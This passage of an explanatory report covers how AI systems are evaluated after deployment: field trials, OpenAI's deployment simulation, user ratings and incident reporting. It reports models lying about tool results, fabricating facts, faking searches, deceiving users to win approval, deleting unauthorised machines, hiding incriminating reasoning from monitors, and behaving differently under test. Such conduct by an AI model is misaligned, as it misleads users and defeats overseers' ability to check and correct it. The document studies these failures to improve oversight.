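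New tools can make an old error more dangerous without making it more common. Suppose the clinic lets its note-taker send prescriptions directly to the pharmacy. The share of wrong notes stays the same, but the nurse who used to type in each prescription can no longer catch the mistakes. Testing every arrangement in advance soon becomes impractical, since ten optional features that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations. Testing each feature separately is feasible but can miss problems that arise only in combination. Several changes in the GPT-4o update, for example, had looked beneficial on their own.

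Learning in use would alter a system even more, because every interaction would change its weights. The Oxford Martin initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from what satisfies its users. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If 95 in 100 of them do, an assistant that learns to comply when users object will satisfy nearly all of them, but it will also help the five who have no legitimate reason. After six months, the results of the original refusal test would no longer apply to the assistant in use.

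The example is hypothetical, and the initiative wrote in January 2026 that the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale. Its suggestions include logging what a system learns and automatically re-evaluating it if it moves beyond a set limit from its tested state. Someone would have to detect that drift while the system was in use, and a model that also learned from its evaluations might learn only to pass them.

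People also change their behaviour in response to a system. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of Epic's model after four American health systems had begun using it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order them could therefore help make the patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones, which suggests that the effect was small, but a test on records from before deployment could not have captured it.

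### What a trial at a few sites can establish

A central evaluator could discover many of the failures described above before release by testing systems with real people in real workplaces. The problems with the medical chatbots and the Thai photographs would have cost little to find this way. Much larger field trials are also possible. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the GPT-4o tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months.

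Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range extended from 45% lower to 8% higher. These results make a large benefit or a large increase in common harms unlikely, which no benchmark could have shown. Clinicians' notes also contained better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI. None of the 33 serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

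If 16 randomly chosen clinics had no problems of the kind that depend on a clinic's customs, that would show with 95% confidence only that such problems affect fewer than about 17% of clinics. The Kenyan clinics were not chosen at random, and all belonged to one private urban network with regular audits and feedback to staff, so the result may not hold for rural or public clinics.

An average can also hide differences between sites. Agweyu and colleagues estimated how much the tool's effect varied from clinic to clinic, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. If the average odds ratio is 0.76 and the effects follow a bell curve, then 95% of similar clinics have a ratio between:

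0.76 × e^(−1.96 × 0.22) ≈ 0.5 and 0.76 × e^(1.96 × 0.22) ≈ 1.2

The tool would then halve the odds of treatment failure at some clinics and slightly raise them at others. But 16 clinics are too few to measure the variation well, and the trial's range for the standard deviation extends to 0.67. At that value, the odds ratios would run from about 0.2 to 2.8, so a tool that helps on average could nearly triple the odds of failure at a few clinics.

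Epic tested its second sepsis model at three sites and found an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, so Epic's three-site test had given a fair idea of the model's general quality. The right alert threshold varied much more. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could set the threshold at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected, even though each site had already tuned the model on its own patients.

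How quickly a hospital's laboratory returned results also mattered. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Following this advice excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, and Michigan could not have predicted the difference from a trial at Emory.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each health system validate the model locally. A hospital can do part of this without risk by running the model silently, scoring real patients without showing staff the alerts. It can use the silent run to find the right alert threshold and count missing blood tests. But a silent run can't show whether nurses will start ignoring the alerts after a week of false alarms, so the hospital would still need to try them on a few wards before using them more widely.

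## Forecasting failures by replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation resembles the silent run of a sepsis model, because the new model replies to real messages but the users never see its replies. The evaluation is still centrally designed, since OpenAI picks the conversations and writes the grading instructions. But users wrote the test cases, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess what people will ask.

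### The five steps

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method at OpenAI, first draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. They keep only the part of each conversation up to and including the sampled message.

In the second step, the new model answers that message. If somebody had sent GPT-5.2 forty messages about a tax return, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange and reply to the last message. It writes only one reply because there is no user to respond to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

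Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Fourth, the team adds anything important to its list, freezes the instructions for each grader and counts the failures. If the graders flag K replies out of N, the forecast is:

forecast prevalence = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

The extra half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no failures. With no failures in 200,000 replies, for example, the forecast would be about 0.25 failures per 100,000.

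In the fifth step, after release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast. Few evaluations include such a step. A benchmark score of 67% isn't a prediction of what users will experience, so their experience can't prove it wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from which software had removed details that could identify the users. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest with three earlier models in the same series. The graders, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

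Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome, and some of those were made after the model's release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks. The team did not look at the real failure rates until the next day, but the second set benefited from engineering work that a developer deciding in March whether to release the model would not have had.

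### Successes and failures

The GPT-5.4 forecasts ranged from nearly exact to badly wrong. These are six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
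| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became about three times as common, and the forecast was off by only 4%. Developers could not have predicted the increase from the old model's record.

Calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1, occurs when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The team forecast that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The team also forecast the wrong direction of change for emotional reliance, which OpenAI had been treating as a launch concern since the previous October.

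For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across three releases, both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

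Nine of the 13 cases come from the earlier releases, which the team studied in retrospect. The challenging prompts gave six wrong predictions, three of them about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. Perfect scores are a weakness of a fixed test set, but they account for much of the gap between the two methods.

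A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, but doesn't mention that this figure covers only changes of that size. Over all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 (74%), compared with 16 (59%) for the challenging prompts. Before release, a developer would have seen it predict a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, so such a warning deserves attention.

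Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

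The team's main registered test was whether the simulation would beat that simple forecast of no change. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real outcome of K failures in N replies:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower, and therefore better, score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

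The score gives most weight to common failures, so three categories largely decided the result. The simulation did better than a forecast of no change on lying about tools, but it lost that advantage on fabricated facts and fell behind on calculator hacking. A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when rates change little. Measured by the ratio between forecast and actual rate, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

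The simulation did better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not call this confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, although the correction made the rival method stronger. The forecasts they registered in March, before the release, did not beat either method by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

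### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's deployment conditions. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment.

Suppose the simulation gives 4 failures per 100,000 replies on GPT-5.2's conversations and 6 on GPT-5.4's, while real use of GPT-5.4 produces 24. The change in traffic then accounts for a factor of 1.5 (6/4) and the artificial environment for a factor of 4 (24/6), which multiply to the full error of a factor of 6. If one error raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they partly cancel, and the forecast can be close to the real rate even though the simulation is inaccurate.

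Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team had generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and suspects this was the main cause. It has since fixed the mismatch.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this good news, because the company expects the environment to be easier to improve than the match between old and new traffic. That is fair for the releases it studied, but the GPT-5.2 conversations ended less than six weeks before the GPT-5.4 ones began, and both came from the same product. Williams and colleagues, who wrote the paper, warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

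Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it did between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this drift. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

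### Simulating tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network. By the time an evaluator replays the task, the files have changed. The evaluator also can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it would delete something important.

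Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, so that a repeated command would get the original answer. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

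To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. The team had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, although it also strengthened the judge. When OpenAI repeated the test for a later model, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

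A simulated ending that looks real might still contain too few or too many failures. Williams and colleagues checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, and the simulated failure rates were close to the real ones. The sample contained only sessions from OpenAI's own staff for which the company had the full state of the code. Customers' agents may work with systems that OpenAI can't copy.

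### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can ruin a measurement even when the test prompts are otherwise well chosen. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, an evaluator will see cheating in only 0.01% of them and underestimate the real rate by a factor of 100. Real models are unlikely to be so consistent, but OpenAI says that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests of alignment.

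Williams and colleagues tested in several ways whether GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use. First, they gave a fresh copy of the model a finished conversation and asked which of the two it came from. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, which included mathematics problems, coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, the figure was 98.9% to 100%.

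The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their form, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mislabelled came from people who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork. A replayed conversation looks real because all of it except the last reply is real.

These figures measure how well the model can recognise a test when asked. To see how often it thinks about being tested while working, the team examined its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of the reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in simulated use. The graders found no such remarks in the mathematics and coding benchmarks, although the model could identify nearly all of those tests when asked. A near-100%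 detection rate therefore doesn't mean that the model was thinking about the test while working. However, the model might also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Simulated conversations produced fewer such remarks than real ones, although one might fear the opposite. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one participant attributed the difference to surprises that make models suspicious, such as tool errors or a file that has changed since the model last read it, and said that a simulation without realistic tools has fewer of them. If so, the simulation resembles real use less closely than the similar detection rates suggest.

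### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators usually can't see users' conversations with a developer's models, so Williams and colleagues tested how well the method works with public data. They used WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published.

The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent conversations. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

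Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. Replaying WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although users had written those messages to models from years earlier. But 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, which leaves room for serious mistakes.

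WildChat was much less useful for failures involving tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting, so evaluators can't use them to learn how an agent will behave three hours into a coding job.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar failures rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where errors became about three times larger. This makes sense because a grader can't easily detect the doubt behind a confident answer if it appears only in the reasoning.

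Public data allows comparisons between companies that no developer could make with its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which uses invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those models agreed almost perfectly. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal something about severe failures, but Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores also depend largely on ordinary failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

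Nobody compared these results for the other companies' models with real use. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to do this, since only they have the conversations. Outsiders also can't reproduce the main results from public data, because OpenAI obtained them with its own model, conversations and graders.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. The next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not report how those forecasts turned out. It explains that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

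This is disappointing, because the method's best feature is that its forecasts can be checked against real use. The developer could have kept the old version running alongside the new one for one release. If a developer improves its method before every launch, it will never have a record to judge the method by.

In the July card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5. Within that total, it predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It also predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and the simulated replies contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for the number of comparisons. In 20 comparisons with no real change, about two would pass this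 test by chance.

The card compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one rather than with real use, which is a sensible way to reduce environment error. If the simulation halves the rate of a failure for both models, the ratio between them will still be right. The comparison won't help if the simulated environment affects the two models differently, for example because only one relies heavily on a tool that the simulation handles badly.

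The clearest success since the paper is a forecast of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave when used by OpenAI's own staff. In simulated coding tasks, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size. In one case, an employee had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on those. The sample for this forecast included sessions with an unfinished version of Sol, so the forecast was partly based on real use of the new model.

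In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things in it. Earlier simulations of coding tasks relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour. If this one did too, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Astra also behaved better in other tests in the card, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

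### What replaying old conversations leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's business. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the version of ChatGPT for large companies, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The rural clinic's note-taker would use the API, so the sample could not have included any of its dictation containing "rounds". The team checked its forecasts against the same part of the traffic, so their accuracy there is not evidence of how accurate they would be for other users and products.

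Replay works best for catching new behaviour in situations that past conversations already cover. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, for example, but users had already been asking earlier models to do sums. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release if they had run it then. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release couldn't show whether the simulation would have missed one.

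New situations have no past conversations to replay, and more computing power would not supply any. This happens, for example, when the clinic's doctors learn to dictate in fragments or when the clinic connects the note-taker to the pharmacy.

Writing only one reply also limits what the method can find in long conversations. If a user already believes that ChatGPT is revealing the secrets of the universe, replay can show whether the new model would encourage the belief at that point. This useful test resembles what Nicholls and colleagues did with their invented user Lee. But because the old model wrote the earlier replies, replay can't show whether the new model would have led the user to that belief, or whether a better early answer would have stopped it from developing.

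Replaying past conversations also cannot detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, far short of the one-in-10-million catastrophe discussed earlier. OpenAI also has a tool called LASER, which it describes as a way to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Such a tool could reduce the number of conversations needed to find rare failures, provided that the evaluator corrects for the selection, as in stratified sampling.

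The last limit is grader error, which the fifth step can't reveal because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. If they miss nine failures in ten both times, the forecast and the measured rate will both be a tenth of the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. For example, a grader that wrongly passes "twice daily" in a simulated medical note will also pass it in a real one. False alarms can distort both figures in the same way, and OpenAI concedes in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts isn't very precise.

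An audit may also miss a failure that nobody has described to it. OpenAI tested this on the monitor it uses for coding agents by removing the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. According to the GPT-5.5 card, the monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so most of these failures would have been recorded in the data without anyone reviewing them. OpenAI said it was working on ways to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to reviewers' attention.

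Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only under the full range of real use. She has a reasoning model read what users write after a reply, because their response may show that something went wrong even if the reply looked fine. Deployment simulation can't use this evidence, since nobody has responded to a simulated reply.

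## User ratings, complaints and incident reports as evidence of failure

After a release, people can also give feedback deliberately by rating a single answer, complaining about an experience with the product, or reporting an incident in which it caused harm or nearly did. These kinds of feedback differ in what the person knows and in how much of it reaches someone who can act on it.

### What each signal conveys

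When a doctor at the rural clinic clicks thumbs-up on a draft note, she knows what she dictated and whether the draft looks right to her. The developer receives only the click and can't tell whether she liked the accuracy, the layout or the speed. Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. A doctor who has overlooked "twice daily" has no reason to click thumbs-down, and the patient who will take the medicine never sees the note.

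A complaint can describe an experience that lasted for weeks. The person can explain what they were trying to do and what went wrong, but often can't supply the exact wording or the model version. Complaints also miss people who liked the behaviour that harmed them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting off relationships. But one person wrote that AI validation had improved a woman's mental health and life. The 9.5% is a share of what people chose to write about, so it doesn't measure how many users flattery has harmed.

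An incident report describes an event, such as a hospital admitting a patient who took seven times the intended dose. The doctor who reports it knows the outcome, but may not know that an AI wrote the patient's medical note. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages before a harm appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within its scope.

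Losses compound across these stages. If 90% of one kind of incident survive each stage, 53% reach the database, but if only half survive each stage, fewer than 2% do. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user has a good chance of reaching it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

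### Why users approve of harmful answers

Before OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in the laboratory that training on users' approval could have worse results. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

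In one task, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

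Most real users would probably object to such encouragement, so the team also tried a version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. Encouraging everybody would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but the retrained model learned to recognise the 2% from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. To detect the problem, a central evaluator would have had to include a made-up gullible user in the tests.

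The experiment used Llama 3, which is long out of date, and the researchers deliberately wrote signs of gullibility into some users' backgrounds, so the results can't show how often a current product would do the same. But the reasons Williams, Carroll and colleagues give for distrusting ratings still apply. People like answers that agree with them, and they rate an answer before they know its consequences. They also can't see everything a model does on their behalf, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

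Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or script personal decisions such as what to text a partner. Users gave a thumbs-up to all three kinds more often than to the average conversation.

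The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had adopted the AI's judgements or acted on its scripts against their own values, because users often expressed regret in these conversations. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me" after sending messages the AI had drafted. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. A thumbs-down can therefore indicate harm that the user has noticed, but users may give a thumbs-up to a conversation that misled them because they don't know that what they now believe is false.

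Users weren't offered an alternative to such answers, so the study doesn't show that people prefer them to better ones. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and the classifier made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and is often used to train chatbots. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts that invited harmful replies. This made little difference to the share of harmful answers, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged them nor corrected the problem.

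### Analysing reports together

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach called aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one named system, and somebody analyses the reports together as they arrive to learn how the system behaves. Certain findings then lead to action, such as returning to an earlier version or setting new rules for using the product.

Suppose one clinic reports the error over "rounds", another reports a wrong dose for tablets taken after dialysis, and a third reports a problem with an injection due on alternate Fridays. Each error looks like a local oddity, but together they suggest that the note-taker handles schedules badly. No clinic could have known this from its own error, but a developer who sees all three can write a test for it. Dai and colleagues describe a real hospital system that studied clinicians' comments on an AI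 scribe. They give errors with medicines taken on a schedule as an example of the patterns such reports can reveal.

The value of a reporting scheme depends largely on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but can also ignore or hide the findings. A hospital can change its own rules and press its supplier for fixes. An outside charity or government agency is more independent, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain and can't change the system. In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

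Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems from other fields. One is run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, and the bank has to respond. The process is the same even if thousands of other customers have the same problem. As far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in these complaints have never led to further enforcement or legislation. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the same complaints, so the limitation seems to come from how the bureau uses the complaints.

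Two federal health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. According to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*, the agencies accept all reports without first judging whether the vaccine caused the problem. People report only a small fraction of adverse events to VAERS, though they are more likely to report serious ones.

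In early 2021, doctors published cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Those cases didn't show who was most at risk, but later analyses of VAERS reports showed that the problem was concentrated in young men. *Risk of Myocarditis and Pericarditis among Young Adults following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccinations* found the highest reporting rate among males aged 12 to 17, at about 6 cases of myocarditis or a related inflammation per 100,000 second doses. It still called for further studies to confirm the risk.

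Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, asked how much sooner a routine test could have identified the group. Their test compares a group's share of reports with its share of the people who use the product:

over-representation = share of reports from the group / share of users in the group

If men aged 18 to 29 made up 10% of vaccinated people and 30% of myocarditis reports, for example, they would be over-represented by a factor of 3. This could mean that they are at greater risk or merely that they report more. If the group files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average, then:

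group's risk relative to the average ≥ over-representation / b

If a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and b is at most 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But if b could be as high as 3, over-representation by a factor of 3 doesn't show that the group's risk is above average.

The team ran the test on the real myocarditis reports in the order they arrived. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, a point reached between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test and the level of over-representation it required. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 between 8 May and 6 June, around the time regulators first allowed the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

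This result is impressive, but it relied on hindsight. The researchers knew to select reports of myocarditis, though they suggest that the doctors' published cases could have prompted the same choice at the time. The test therefore shows how quickly reports can reveal who is affected once somebody suspects a problem, but not how quickly they would reveal an unknown one.

Users sometimes organise the analysis themselves. Somebody posts a strange result, others try to reproduce it, and together they work out whether it is part of a pattern. Shen and colleagues named this "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. Participants can bring knowledge of their own culture or profession that a central evaluator lacks. They also need one another's results. In a related study, people were often unsure whether what they had seen counted as harm until they knew what others had experienced.

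Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran a more organised project called RegretsReporter. In 2020 and 2021, it offered a browser extension with which people could report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues report that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. No viewer could have discovered the language difference alone. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study had led to specific changes in its recommendations.

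A similar project, FairFare, collected pay data from rideshare drivers, and its figures helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation. But outside projects like these often depend on grants, and many end when the money runs out.

### A ratio of reports

Outsiders often don't know how many people use a system, or who they are. They can still compare the reports about one system with the reports about others, a method that drug researchers call disproportionality analysis. Suppose an organisation has received 1,000 reports about one model, of which 60 mention invented medicine doses. It has also received 4,000 reports about other models, of which 40 mention the same problem. The proportional reporting ratio is:

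(60 / 1,000) / (40 / 4,000) = 6% / 1% = 6

*Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, a study of one drug's side effects, treats a ratio above 2 as noteworthy if its range of statistical uncertainty is entirely above 1. In the invented example, the 95% range runs from about 4 to 9, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

The ratio is calculated only from counts of reports, so it can be 6 even if the model invents doses no more often than the others. Suppose every model invents a dose in one conversation in 10,000, and people have had 10 million conversations with the first model and 40 million with the others. The failure has then occurred 1,000 times on the first model and 4,000 times on the others. If users report 1% of the failures on the other models, the organisation receives 40 reports. If a news story has made users of the first model more alert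 and they report 6%, it receives 60. If it also receives 940 reports about other matters on the first model and 3,960 on the others, invented doses make up 6% of reports on the first model and 1% on the others, which gives a ratio of 6.

Drug researchers call this problem notoriety bias. *Contributions of Pharmacovigilance to the Understanding of Risks Associated with Ibuprofen* lists it among the reasons reports may rise during certain periods.

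The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with doses. If the developer fixed other faults and the 940 unrelated reports fell to 440, the ratio would rise to 12 without any more wrong doses. A model that was six times as bad in every respect might have a ratio of 1, because its users would report everything more often. Sharma and colleagues consider a similar explanation for why troubling conversations made up a growing share of Claude's rated conversations during their study. As models make fewer basic errors, fewer people may rate those errors, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the total.

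The ratio also cannot show how common a failure is, because 60 reports might represent 60 wrong doses or 60,000. The same limit applies to medicine. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes studies that found only a moderate to weak correlation between such ratios and risks measured by more reliable methods, even for side effects that suit the comparison. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe a guideline that experts wrote partly because misread ratios had caused unjustified alarm and made real dangers harder to spot.

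A ratio of 6 is still a good reason to investigate. The organisation could read the 60 reports, turn them into test questions and ask every model the same questions. The developer could also take a random sample of conversations about medicines and ask a pharmacist to check the doses. Only this step would measure prevalence, and it would cost far less than checking random conversations for every possible fault.

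### Incident databases and missing exposure

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, contained 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor contained 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. Both draw mainly on news articles. The OECD's monitor uses language models to group articles into incidents within a moving four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later may be counted as a separate incident.

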